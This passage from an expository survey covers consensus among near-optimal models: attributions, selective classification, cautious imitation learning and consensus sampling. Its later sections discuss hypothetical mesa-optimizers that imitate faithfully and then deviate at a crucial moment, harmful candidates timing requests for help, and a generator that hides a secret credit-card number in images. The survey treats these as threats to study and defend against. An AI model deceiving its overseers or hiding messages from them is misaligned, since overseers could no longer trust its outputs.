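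Strict consensus leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$ incomparable. All four networks agree that $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ raised the prediction, and that $x_1$ and $x_2$ each contributed more than $x_3$. They disagree about the sign of $x_4$, so it is left out. Of the ten statements possible with four features, four about signs and six about pairs, strict consensus keeps five.

This result was partly luck. If each network is equally likely to favour either input, four networks will all favour the same one an eighth of the time, and the rule would then permit a claim that the inputs differ when they don't. Sampling more networks from the Rashomon set would make this error less likely.

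Laberge also proves that every ranking in the strict consensus appears in the results of both averaging methods, as long as all the averaged models are within the tolerance and an averaged model's attributions are the average of the individual models' attributions. If one feature has a smaller attribution than another in every model, and both have settled signs, then its average attribution and average rank are also smaller. Switching from averaging to consensus therefore removes some statements and adds none. The averages are compromises in Nixon and Carpenter's sense, because they can contain rankings that don't hold in some good models. Rankings in the consensus can still be false, since an error common to all the models would appear in all three summaries.

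### House prices

Laberge's study of real house prices covers 1,460 sales and 19 numerical features. The models are additive regressions that predict the logarithm of the price. They are linear in their weights, so the ellipsoid formula applies exactly. The consensus therefore covers every model in the class whose error is within the tolerance, including models nobody trained. The best model had a typical error of 0.141 on the training data, and the Rashomon set includes models with errors up to 0.1444.

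Three pairs of features were closely correlated, such as the area of the garage and the number of cars it holds. The more a good model relies on one feature in a pair, the less it relies on the other. For a house that sold for $40,000, the fifth-lowest price in the data, some good models give the garage's area a positive attribution and others a negative one. The same is true of the number of cars, so neither feature appears in the consensus. When Laberge treated the two as a single feature, the garage lowered the predicted price in every good model, by about 6% on average. Grouping two features of the basement gave a similar result. These results parallel the sum $w_1 + w_2$ in the table, and they suggest that the choice of statements may be the reason an analyst finds no consensus.

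The models also agreed on something false. They all overestimated the price of the $40,000 house, with predictions ranging from $70,000 to $100,000.

For 32% of the houses, the good models did not agree on whether the price was above or below average. Most of these houses had predicted prices close to the average, where a small disagreement is enough to change the sign of the gap. Laberge's remedy is to compare them instead with the houses whose predicted prices were in the lowest quarter. With that comparison, the models agreed on the sign of the gap for 97% of the previously unexplained houses. An analyst can now explain why such a house costs more than a cheap one, but still can't say whether it costs more than the average one.

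Other kinds of model may agree on much less. *Rashomon in the Streets* measures how much similarly accurate models of traffic scenes agree when they rank all their features by importance, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement. Agreement averaged 0.32 among models that used pairs of objects and 0.07 among neural networks that used a graph of the whole scene. The neural networks are likely to be unanimous on hardly any comparisons of two features' importance.

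### How large the tolerance should be

Raising the tolerance ε can only add models to the set, so it can only remove statements from the consensus. Laberge plots the share of possible statements that remain in the consensus against ε, and the curve never rises. At zero tolerance, the set contains only the best model, which ranks every feature, and at a high enough tolerance no statements remain.

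For linear regression, we can calculate the ε at which each statement drops out of the consensus. The models all agree on the sign of $a \cdot w$ as long as ε is below $(a \cdot w_{\text{best}})^2 / (a^\top A^{-1} a)$. The last column of the table lists this threshold for each statement. The threshold is the counterpart of Bremer support for evolutionary trees, and it is worth reporting with each statement because readers can then apply their own tolerance.

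The curve's elbow, where a steep fall gives way to a flat stretch, depends on which questions the analyst asks. That list has nothing to do with which models are good, so the elbow is not a sound basis for choosing the tolerance. In the example, the four signs disappear at tolerances of 0.0125, 0.0475, 0.19 and 2.14. The curve drops quickly until 0.19 and is then flat for a long way, so the elbow is at 0.19, where only the sign of the sum is left. If the analyst had not asked about $w_1$, the elbow would have been at 0.0475.

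The elbow also doesn't depend on the amount of data. Suppose the linear model is correct, with normally distributed noise of variance 1. The standard 95% confidence region for the two weights is then almost exactly the ellipse for ε = 0.05 with 120 cases, and the ellipse for ε = 0.0005 with 12,000. If the correlation and the best weights stay the same, this increase in data makes all the ranges in the table ten times narrower and settles all four signs, but the elbow stays where it was. I can see no argument for using the elbow except that it is a convenient way to describe how the consensus shrinks as ε grows.

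Laberge's own recommendation is closer to the confidence region. He chooses ε so that the set contains the best model in the class with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Anything true of every member is then true of the best model with the same probability, even though nobody knows which one it is. He calls this a capture bound. When each prediction is either right or wrong and the reference model is chosen before seeing the data, the bound allows error rates up to $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ above the reference model's, where δ is the accepted risk of missing the best model. With 10,000 cases and a 5% risk, this is about 0.024, close to the sampling term in Fisher and colleagues' formula.

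The limit of 0.1444 for house prices also came from a capture bound, but with stronger assumptions. Laberge assumed that prices are the best additive model's predictions plus independent noise, fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to the errors, and simulated the noise 200,000 times to find a loss that the best model would exceed only 5% of the time. But on sales that Kaggle, the site hosting the data, keeps hidden, boosted trees had an error of 0.127, lower than the additive model's 0.150. So part of what he treated as noise may have been predictable, perhaps from features he left out.

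When no capture bound applies, Laberge instead admits into the set any model with a loss up to 5% above the lowest. He accepts that this has no statistical guarantee, and advises testing any model that disagrees with the others against the best one on fresh data. That is good advice under any tolerance, because a single bad model can keep a true statement out of the consensus. *CASHomon Sets* (2026), which builds Rashomon sets from several types of model at once, gives an example. On one task, the models in its mixed set agreed about how important each feature was, but those in a set of decision trees did not, and some of the trees predicted worse than a constant would.

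Laberge argues that a statement isn't trustworthy if another model with a slightly higher loss contradicts it, so we should withhold it even if it is true of the model we are going to deploy. This is convincing if the statement is meant to be about house prices, but the other models are irrelevant when we only want to describe the deployed model.

### Ranges of importance

Fisher and colleagues had already summarised a Rashomon set without listing its members, using a measure they call model reliance. It is a model's loss after scrambling a variable, divided by its loss before. A reliance of 1 means that scrambling makes no difference, and a reliance of 2 means that it doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range of this number over the whole set:

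$$\Big[\min_{f \in R(\varepsilon)} MR(f),\ \max_{f \in R(\varepsilon)} MR(f)\Big]$$

If the low end of the range is well above 1, every good model depends on the variable. If the high end is close to 1, no good model depends on it much, and an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. Fisher and colleagues assumed that some good model relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. Under that assumption, they concluded from such ranges that these variables and possible stand-ins for them are probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS scores.

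Every good model's reliance on a variable falls within the range, so model class reliance is also a form of strict consensus. But it treats one variable at a time, so it can miss agreements about how two variables compare. Suppose two variables are uncorrelated, with best weights of 1 and 0.6 and a tolerance of 0.05. The first weight ranges from 0.78 to 1.22 and the second from 0.38 to 0.82. These ranges overlap, but no good model combines the lowest first weight with the highest second one. The first weight exceeds the second by 0.08 to 0.72, so it is larger in every good model. Laberge and colleagues' method finds such agreements because it compares the two variables within each model.

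A range also doesn't show how common each value is. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) therefore reports both each variable's range and the share of models that use it.

*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) does the same for regressions that may use only a few features, and finds that features 599 and 600 appear nearly interchangeable. If half of the good models use one feature and half use the other, each feature has a share of 50% and a range of reliance that starts at zero, so both look optional. The strict consensus could still include the statement that every good model uses at least one of them.

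### Allowing for a different sample

All of these summaries describe the Rashomon set for one data set, and a slightly different sample can have a very different Rashomon set. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 bootstrap samples from a standard test problem with 124 cases. Each sample consisted of 124 cases drawn at random with replacement, so some cases appeared more than once and others not at all. The number of decision trees in the Rashomon set varied from ten to over ten thousand across samples. In one sample, the importance of one variable ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, where 0 means no importance, so some good trees did without it. In another it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which would make it essential to every good tree, so two researchers who followed the same procedure could have reached opposite conclusions about whether a good tree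 needs the variable.

Their solution is to average over the samples. For each bootstrap sample $b$, they find the Rashomon set $R_b$ and work out what fraction of its members give variable $j$ an importance $\phi_j$ of at most $k$. The Rashomon Importance Distribution is the average of these fractions over $B$ samples:

$$RID_j(k) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{\#\{f \in R_b : \phi_j(f) \le k\}}{\#R_b}$$

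One sample might have ten good trees, two of which give the variable no positive importance, and another might have 10,000 good trees, half of which give it no positive importance. The value at $k = 0$ is then the average of 0.2 and 0.5, or 0.35, because every sample counts equally, however many good trees it has. A tree that is good in many samples contributes many times, so the method gives more weight to explanations that survive small changes in the data.

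Donnelly and colleagues prove that their estimate converges as the number of bootstrap samples grows. To relate it to the process that generated the data, they have to assume that models close to that process in loss are also close to it in how important each variable is. They argue that this assumption is realistic for linear and additive models. In their main application, the method pointed to the gene LINC00486 as important for predicting HIV levels in human T cells, a link nobody had studied before.

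The distribution is a compromise among the good trees rather than a summary of what they all agree on. Every tree within a sample counts equally, so a variable appears more important if the trees that use it happen to come in many minor variants. Majority consensus has the same problem when it counts tied evolutionary trees. A stricter use of the same calculations would call a variable important only if every good tree in every bootstrap sample relies on it. With 500 samples, very few variables would meet that standard.

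*Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) compared SHAP explanations from the three best kinds of model on each of five public data sets, training them on progressively larger samples. Explanations from models trained on fewer than 128 cases varied widely, and the models agreed more as the samples grew. But three models are a small sample of a Rashomon set, and the whole set would agree on at most what these three do.

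Using more models also helps, up to a point. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranks variables by how much the losses of the best trees rise when a variable is removed. On a data set about bank customers, the ranking from the single best tree was a poor guide to the ranking from the best 10,000 trees, with a correlation of −0.22. The ranking from the best 100 trees had a correlation of 0.64 with the ranking from the best 10,000.

 

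### Allowing for variables that nobody measured

*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* returns to unanimity, and widens the set until it also covers sampling error and missing variables. For a loss between 0 and 1, it admits every model in the class with a loss, including any penalty for complexity, of at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{unobs}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(C/\delta)}{2n}} + \lambda_{\text{sup}}$$

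The first term is the analyst's upper limit on the loss of any model obtained by fixing the missing variables at possible values. An analyst who sets it low believes that the data already include most of what matters. The second term allows for chance variation in the sample. In it, $C$ is an upper bound on the number of models in the population's Rashomon set, and δ is the accepted risk of leaving out a model that belongs. The third term is the largest complexity penalty in the class, so that the penalty can't exclude an accurate model.

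The count of good models is useful here because the allowance must be larger for a larger set, though only slightly. With 10,000 cases and a 5% risk, the second term is about 0.029 for a million models and 0.034 for a billion.

The method then finds the lowest and highest importance of a variable over this wider set, and widens that interval to allow for error in measuring importance. If the whole interval is above zero, the variable matters even after accounting for unmeasured variables, provided the analyst's limit is right and the class contains the models in question.

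Data on loan defaults illustrate why the missing variables matter. When the models could use only the percentage of a borrower's accounts that carry a balance, the interval for that feature excluded zero, so every good model relied on it. After Donnelly and colleagues added other features, the interval included zero, so the models had agreed only because they all lacked the same information. An external estimate of the borrower's risk, by contrast, remained important throughout.

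Wider Rashomon sets are harder to search, and a single model that disagrees is enough to remove a statement from a strict consensus. In *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, Li, Deng and Barnard therefore propose searching for a small group of good models whose attributions differ from each other as much as possible. The search can start from any reference model and use any loss function. A few such models can be more useful for checking unanimity than thousands of near-copies of the best model.

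## Predicting or acting only where all plausible models agree

Laberge and colleagues used unanimity to decide which explanations to give. A program can use the same rule for predictions. It predicts the outcome of a case only if every plausible model gives the same answer, and otherwise abstains, perhaps by passing the case to a person. Several theorems state what this guarantees and how often the program must abstain.

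### When some model makes no errors

In the simplest setting, a fixed rule determines every outcome, and that rule is in the model class. The models that classify every training case correctly form the version space, which is a Rashomon set where both the tolerance and the lowest loss are zero. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) study predicting only where all models in the version space agree.

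Suppose a blood test gives a reading between 0 and 1, and patients are ill if their reading is at or above some unknown threshold. In the training data, the highest reading of a healthy patient is 0.4 and the lowest reading of an ill one is 0.6. The version space contains every threshold above 0.4 and up to 0.6. All of these classify a reading of 0.3 as healthy and a reading of 0.7 as ill. They disagree about 0.5, so the program abstains there.

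The strategy never makes an error, and the proof takes three lines:

1. The true rule classifies every training case correctly, so it is in the version space.
2. The strategy predicts only where all members of the version space give the same answer.
3. Wherever it predicts, its answer is therefore the true rule's answer.

This holds for every possible sample, including unrepresentative ones. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other strategy with the same guarantee can predict more often. When two members of the version space disagree about a case, either could be the true rule, because both fit all the data. Any prediction for that case will be wrong if the member that disagrees with it is the true rule.

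The cost is abstention. For a class of $|F|$ rules and $m$ training cases, the strategy abstains on at most a share

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(|F|\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

of new cases, except with probability δ. With 100 rules, 10,000 cases and δ at 5%, the share is 0.7%. With 10,000 rules it is 69%. The corresponding bound for ordinary learning, which only has to find one rule with few errors, grows with the logarithm of $|F|$ and is far smaller.

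El-Yaniv and Wiener show that the faster growth is unavoidable in general. Their example is a class with one rule per item, where each rule labels its own item positive and all others negative. Seeing a negative item eliminates only that item's rule, so the remaining rules still disagree on every unseen item.

The formula doesn't help with infinite classes, where the amount of abstention depends on how the data are distributed. Thresholds form an infinite class, but if readings are spread evenly, the disputed gap shrinks to about $2/m$ of the range. With straight lines that divide points in a plane, the strategy can abstain much more often. In an example from El-Yaniv and Wiener, the positive cases lie on one arc and the negative cases on another, with the arcs bulging towards each other. A new point on either arc sticks out beyond the training points on that arc, so some line that separates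 the training data also separates the new point from its neighbours. The strategy therefore abstains on practically every new case, however large the sample. If the data come from a mixture of normal distributions instead, abstention shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

A program can apply the rule without listing the version space. When the models are straight lines, it adds the new case to the training data, first as a positive and then as a negative, and checks each time whether some line still separates the positives from the negatives. If such a line exists both times, the version space contains lines that disagree about the case, and the program abstains.

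### When every model makes errors

With noisy outcomes, usually no model fits every training case and the version space is empty. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, therefore use a Rashomon set with a positive tolerance, based on training error, and predict only where all its members agree. In later work they called this the low-error selective strategy, or LESS. The tolerance is

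$$\varepsilon = 4\sqrt{\frac{2\left(d\ln\frac{2em}{d}+\ln\frac{8}{\delta}\right)}{m}}$$

where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms and $d$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class is. It is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way, which for thresholds is 1.

Like Laberge with his capture bound, they choose the tolerance so that the set very probably contains the best model in the class. With probability 1 − δ, every relevant model's training error is within ε/2 of its population error. The best model's population error is no higher than that of the model with the lowest training error, so its training error is at most ε above the lowest. When the set contains the best model, the strategy gives that model's answer wherever the set is unanimous.

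Agreement among all the good models does not guarantee that their answer is right. Suppose readings are spread evenly and patients are ill above 0.5, except that those with readings between 0.8 and 0.9 are healthy. The best single threshold is still 0.5, and every threshold near it classifies a reading of 0.85 as ill, so all the good models agree on the wrong answer for that patient. More data would bring their thresholds closer to 0.5, but they would still make this error.

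The tolerance, which is large, partly determines how often the strategy abstains. For thresholds with δ at 5%, the tolerance is 0.23 with 10,000 cases and 0.026 with a million.

It also depends on how differently two models with nearly the same error can predict. If both outcomes are equally likely for every patient in some group, every way of classifying that group has the same expected error. A flexible model class then contains good models that disagree about every patient in the group, and more data won't rule them out.

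Finally, it matters whether the good models disagree about the same cases or different ones. Steve Hanneke's disagreement coefficient, θ, measures this. For any share $r$, some models differ from the best one on at most $r$ of the cases, and θ is the highest ratio of the share of cases on which those models disagree to $r$. For thresholds with evenly spread readings, θ is 2, because the models disagree only on readings within $r$ on either side of the best threshold. In the class with one rule per item, any two rules differ on only two items, but every item has some rules that disagree on it. With 1,000 equally common items, θ is 500.

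El-Yaniv and Wiener combine these into an upper bound on abstention:

$$B\,\theta\,(2\varepsilon)^{\beta}$$

Here $B$ and β describe the noise. A model whose error is $r$ above the best model's differs from the best model on at most a share $Br^{\beta}$ of cases. If the thresholds are noise-free, both $B$ and β are 1, and with a million cases the bound is about 10%. The version space would leave only about 0.0002% of readings in dispute, so allowing for noise that might not be there can leave far more readings in dispute.

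With 100 training cases the tolerance exceeds 1, so every model counts as good and the strategy abstains on every case. In their experiments, El-Yaniv and Wiener instead retrained the model for each new case, forcing it to give the opposite answer on that case, and ranked the cases by how much the training error rose. A small rise means that a nearly equally good model gives the opposite answer. This rise in error is the counterpart of Bremer support, applied to a prediction instead of a group of species.

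They tested the ranking on six medical data sets with linear classifiers and compared it with the usual practice of abstaining on cases close to the model's decision boundary. Their method had significantly lower error on five of the data sets and tied on the sixth. On a diabetes data set, the usual method's error never fell below 8%, however often it abstained, while the error of their method fell steadily to zero. This is good evidence for looking for models that disagree, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover these results.

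### Acting in a person's place

Acting raises a further difficulty because a mistake can change every later situation. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) studies a program that takes over a person's work and learns by watching that person choose. Earlier theory assumed that the environment restarts, which erases the effects of past mistakes. In this paper, it never restarts, so the program must avoid serious mistakes from the beginning.

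The program, called the imitator, starts with a list of candidate models of the person. Each gives a probability for every action, given everything that has happened so far. The list can be infinite, such as all programs that run within a certain time limit. Each candidate also has a prior weight, which might be higher for shorter programs. At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It updates the weights. Whenever the person chose an action, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability which that candidate gave the action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The results are called posterior weights.
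2. It ranks the candidates by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that candidate and all those above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept candidate gives, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually sum to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the person to choose.

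As an example, take four candidate models of a travel agent who has to pick one of three restaurants.

| Candidate | Posterior weight | Restaurant 1 | Restaurant 2 | Restaurant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With α at 0.1, the imitator keeps A and B but drops C because 0.08 is less than a tenth of 0.98. The lowest probabilities are then 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so it asks with probability 0.2. With α at 0.05, it also keeps C, so the lowest probabilities are all 0.1 and it asks with probability 0.7. With α at 0.01, it keeps all four and asks with probability 0.9.

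This is a strict consensus on probabilities. Every kept candidate assigns a probability of at least 0.5 to the person picking the first restaurant, and the imitator relies only on that. If each candidate put all its probability on a single action, the imitator would act only when every candidate predicted the same action, as in the version space.

The guarantee requires the true model of the person to be on the list. If that model has prior weight $w$, the imitator keeps it at every step with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. This is because the reciprocal of the true model's posterior weight starts at $1/w$ and never rises on average, so by a standard inequality the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha/w$. Until then, the true model has a weight of at least $\alpha$, which is enough for the imitator to keep it.

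While the true model is in the kept set, the imitator never picks an action on its own with a higher probability than the person would. It can also get the action by asking. If it asks with probability $q_t$ at step $t$, its total probability for any action is at most $1+q_t$ times the person's. Events therefore stay close to what they would have been as long as the imitator seldom asks, and Cohen and colleagues prove that asking becomes rare:

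$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t q_t^3\Big] \;\le\; \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions. An endless sum of cubes can be finite only if $q_t$ dwindles, though the imitator may never stop asking altogether.

Their main result, which follows from this bound, is an upper limit on the probability of any event within a fixed number of steps with the imitator acting, provided that the imitator keeps the true model throughout. The less likely the event would have been with the person acting the whole time, the lower the limit, and the limit goes to zero as that probability does.

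A smaller α makes the imitator less likely to drop the true model, but steeply raises the bound on how much it asks. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below $w$, which is unknown and has to be estimated. In a comment on an online post about the paper, Koen Holtman gave an example of an α that is too large. With ten billion equally weighted candidates and an α of one in 10,000, the imitator keeps only 10,000 candidates, and the true model is probably not among them. The kept candidates could then all agree on a disastrous action. With α below one in ten billion, the imitator keeps every candidate.

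Cohen and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. There were 531,441 candidates, and α was $10^{-14}$. About 12,300 of the 32,768 steps called for a recommendation. The imitator asked 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

The theorems' bounds are too loose to tell us much about a run of this length. If the candidates start with equal weight, the bound on the sum of cubes is about $2\times10^{50}$. The bound on bad events drops below 1 only for events the travel agent would cause with a probability below about $e^{-6\times10^{19}}$. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on α is disappointing and suspect that better bounds may exist. So far, the theorems show that asking eventually dwindles, and the only evidence that it can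 do so quickly comes from the simulation.

### Objections to the imitator

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Michael Cohen (2021) presented the method as a defence against mesa-optimizers, programs that a training process finds and that pursue their own goals. Such a program might predict the person perfectly for years, then give a high probability to a harmful action when that suits its goals. It could only make the imitator ask the person, not take the action, because the imitator would still take the action with no more than the low probability the true model gives it.

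Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, accepts this argument but doubts its assumptions, including that the truth is among the candidates. Cohen had argued that the list can include an exact model of the person being imitated, because the imitator can be larger than that person. Demski replies that even 100 neurons with ten relevant settings each would give $10^{100}$ possible people. An inexact model may not be good enough, because a harmful candidate might sometimes predict better by luck and push the best harmless model out of the kept set. The remaining candidates could then agree on something harmful.

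Cohen and colleagues call the assumption infeasible in many contexts. They think it plausible that if the best approximation on the list gives certain bad events a low probability, the imitator will too, but they have not proved it. This is a serious gap. When the truth is outside the class, LESS still guarantees agreement with the best model in the class, but the imitator has no such guarantee yet.

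One could approximate the method by training a neural network 100 times and acting only where all 100 networks agree. Demski pointed out that this would make the system 100 times slower, and that the networks would probably share faults. If the training method tends to produce harmful networks, all 100 may be harmful. Vlad Mikulik raised a similar worry about correlated errors, and Cohen agreed and said he claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

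Demski thinks the likely deal-breaker is instead that harmful candidates can determine when the imitator asks for help. They might make a self-driving car ask during an emergency manoeuvre. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the world responds the same way whether the imitator or the person picks the action. That assumption is reasonable for restaurant recommendations, where a short delay is harmless, but not for driving.

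The researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, objected that the number of questions could be astronomically large. Suppose there are $N$ equally weighted candidates, only one of them true, and $N$ decisions to make. On each decision, one candidate disagrees with all the others. On all but one of the decisions, that candidate is false and the others are right. On the remaining decision, it is the true model, and the false candidates all propose the same catastrophic action. The imitator can't tell which decision that is, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions therefore grows like $1/w$, where $w$ is the true model's weight, and Christiano thinks $w$ is probably less than $2^{-10^{14}}$ for a model of a human being.

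Cohen replied that this case is contrived. Most false candidates would make mistakes early and often, so each answer should at first eliminate a large fraction of them. The number of questions would then grow only with the logarithm of $1/w$, until most of the remaining candidates were ones that imitate well and err on purpose. Christiano objected that the theorem doesn't include this argument, although safety would depend on it. Cohen agreed, and said it might be hard to formalise as anything more than an extra assumption.

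Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, sketched a modified rule that asks fewer questions. Suppose there are two possible actions, the harmful candidates have a total weight of at most $h$, and the true model has a weight of at least $v$. The program takes an action if the candidates that favour it outweigh the others by more than $h$, or if all candidates favour it. Otherwise it asks. When the program acts, removing the harmful candidates would not change which action has more weight behind it.

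At first, each question splits the remaining weight almost evenly, so the answer eliminates about half of it. Once the remaining weight is close to $h$, each answer still eliminates at least one candidate with a weight of at least $v$. The total is roughly $\log(1/h) + h/v$ questions. If $h$ is one in a thousand and $v$ is one in a million, that is about 1,000 questions. Kosoy gets this improvement by letting the program overrule a minority instead of requiring unanimity.

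Christiano accepted the argument for people who always act the same way in the same situation, so the dispute moved to the size of $h/v$. Cohen expects it to be small, because a harmful program has to compute what the person would do and also determine when to deviate, so it should be longer and have a lower prior weight. Christiano answers that a short program may be able to generate a model of the person, and that this short program could be harmful. If the models are a trillion bits long, he would not be surprised by a difference of 100 bits, which would make the ratio about $2^{100}$. Neither can measure the ratio, so it is still unknown whether the method is practical.

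In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter defend imitation more generally. They argue that an advanced imitator should imitate well, and that a program that killed everyone would be a very poor imitation of a human, since no human has ever done that. They also rebut six published arguments against this view, including one by Christiano. Most of those arguments describe how a subroutine inside the imitator might come to pursue its own goals.

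The basic argument is convincing for typical behaviour but weaker for situations that no human has been in, such as having the power to take over the world, because there are no demonstrations to imitate. A program could also imitate very well on average and still deviate once, at a crucial moment. Checking when plausible models disagree is meant to catch those cases.

Taking the lowest probability can also rule out actions that averaging the candidates would allow. Developers often train a language model to earn rewards while penalising it for straying from a model that only predicts text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that this penalty is unreliable if the predictive model is a Bayesian average of many candidates. Such an average gives some probability to almost any action in an unfamiliar situation, so the penalty for a bad one may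 be small. The paper proposes replacing the average with an imitator that asks for help when uncertain and uses the lowest probability among the candidates it keeps. An action is then ruled out if any of those candidates gives it zero probability.

### Sampling from several models

The imitator has to weigh a vast list of candidates, whereas the method in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) needs only a few already trained models that generate text or images. The paper addresses harms that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. It assumes that at least $s$ of the $k$ models are safe, without knowing which ones.

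Their program picks one of the models at random and draws an output $y$ from it. It then computes the probability that each of the $k$ models would have produced $y$, and accepts $y$ with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}$$

If it rejects $y$, it tries again, and it abstains if all $R$ tries fail. Suppose there are three models and $s$ is 2. If the models give a picture probabilities of 0.02, 0.025 and 0.03, the picture has a 90% chance of being accepted. If two models give it a probability of 0.001 and the third gives it 0.9, perhaps because the third model has hidden a message in it, the chance is about 0.3%.

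The risk of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. In each round, the probability of producing and accepting $y$ is exactly the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models assign to $y$. This can't exceed the average probability that the $s$ safest models assign to it. Summing over all unsafe outputs bounds the risk per round by the average risk of the $s$ safest models, and there are at most $R$ rounds. The proof doesn't depend on what makes an output unsafe, so the guarantee holds for every definition at once.

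The abstention rate is $(1-Z)^R$, where $Z$ is the chance of acceptance in one round and $R$ is the number of rounds. Kalai and colleagues bound this rate using the overlap of the safe models, which is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives to that output. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the program abstains with probability at most $0.9^R$, which is 35% for ten rounds and 0.5% for fifty. But with fifty rounds, the risk may be fifty times that of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method offers a better trade-off between worst-case risk and abstention.

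Setting $s$ to 1 comes closest to unanimity, because a single model can block an output by giving it zero probability. The risk bound still holds, but one malicious model can force the program to abstain every time. Setting $s$ to $k$ is the same as picking a model at random and never abstaining. A majority of the models must be safe and overlap to guarantee that the program doesn't abstain often.

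One test of consensus sampling used 30 image prompts and three sources, two ordinary and one that hid a credit card number in every picture. Consensus sampling never returned an unsafe picture, whereas picking a source at random would return one a third of the time. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. However, the two ordinary sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely. Separately trained language models may overlap very little, and this overlap can shrink exponentially as texts get longer. The method is more practical for yes-or-no decisions and other short answers, where separate models often assign a high probability to the same output.

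*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) tries to eliminate abstention by returning one of the rejected outputs, chosen by a second score, when all $R$ rounds fail. The paper reports better safety and usefulness in experiments. But its risk bound has an extra term, the probability that every round fails times the risk of an unsafe output when that happens. This term is small only if the original method would rarely have abstained. When the models hardly overlap, the program must return an output without any consensus, and the guarantee is weak.

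### Voting instead of requiring unanimity

Another way to avoid abstaining is to take a majority vote among the good models. In *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026) combine the decision trees in a Rashomon set into one predictor, which they call a Rashomon ensemble, to get predictions that don't change much when the training data change slightly. Many trees in such a set make identical predictions, so the researchers remove duplicates and group similar trees into clusters before taking a majority vote. This keeps large groups of near-copies from dominating the result. A unanimity rule doesn't need this correction, because a copy of a model can't add a new disagreement.

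On home-equity credit data, the 5,497 trees in the Rashomon set produced only 347 distinct patterns of prediction. Edelhertz and colleagues removed random groups of training cases, refitted, and measured how often predictions changed. On average, 4.1% of predictions changed for a single tree and 0.5% for the ensemble. Subbagging, an older method that averages models trained on random subsets of the data, did equally well.

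Edelhertz and colleagues also constructed a data set with few training cases near the boundary between classes, so that many different trees would fit. On this data set, the ensemble cut the average rate of change from 27.5% to 8%, while subbagging cut it to 3.3%. For the least stable case, the ensemble did better, with a rate of 69% against 86% for subbagging. They conclude that Rashomon ensembles are promising but not a general substitute for subbagging.

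The ensemble answers every case, even when the good trees are almost evenly split, so it has none of the guarantees that come from abstaining. It can contradict the best model in the class, which LESS never does when its guarantee holds. Unanimous predictions can also be more stable than majority votes when the training data change. Edelhertz and colleagues cite a proof that, after some training cases are removed, the new Rashomon set lies inside a Rashomon set of the full data with a larger tolerance. If every tree in that larger set makes the same prediction for a case, so does every tree in the new set. A majority vote lacks this protection because it can flip when some of the trees behind it drop out.

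## Finding the members of the set

To work out a strict consensus, a program needs some way of covering every good model, and there are usually far too many candidates to check one by one. Take decision trees that ask yes-or-no questions about $k$ features. A tree of depth at most $d$ is either a single leaf, which gives every case the same prediction, or a first question with a smaller tree on each side. The number of trees is therefore

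$$N_d(k) = 1 + k\,N_{d-1}(k-1)^2, \qquad N_0 = 1$$

With 20 features and a depth of four, there are about $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible trees. A program that checked a billion trees a second would need over 260 years to check them all.

For linear regression, algebra gives the whole set, as with the ellipsoid in Laberge's house-price example. For small decision trees, programs can now list every member. For neural networks, people can only collect a sample of the members.

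### Listing every good tree

*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presented TreeFARMS, the first program to list the whole Rashomon set for sparse trees, meaning trees with few leaves. A tree's objective is the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a penalty λ for each leaf. With 1,000 cases and a penalty of 0.01, an extra leaf lowers the objective only if it corrects more than ten errors. The set contains every tree whose objective is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the lowest.

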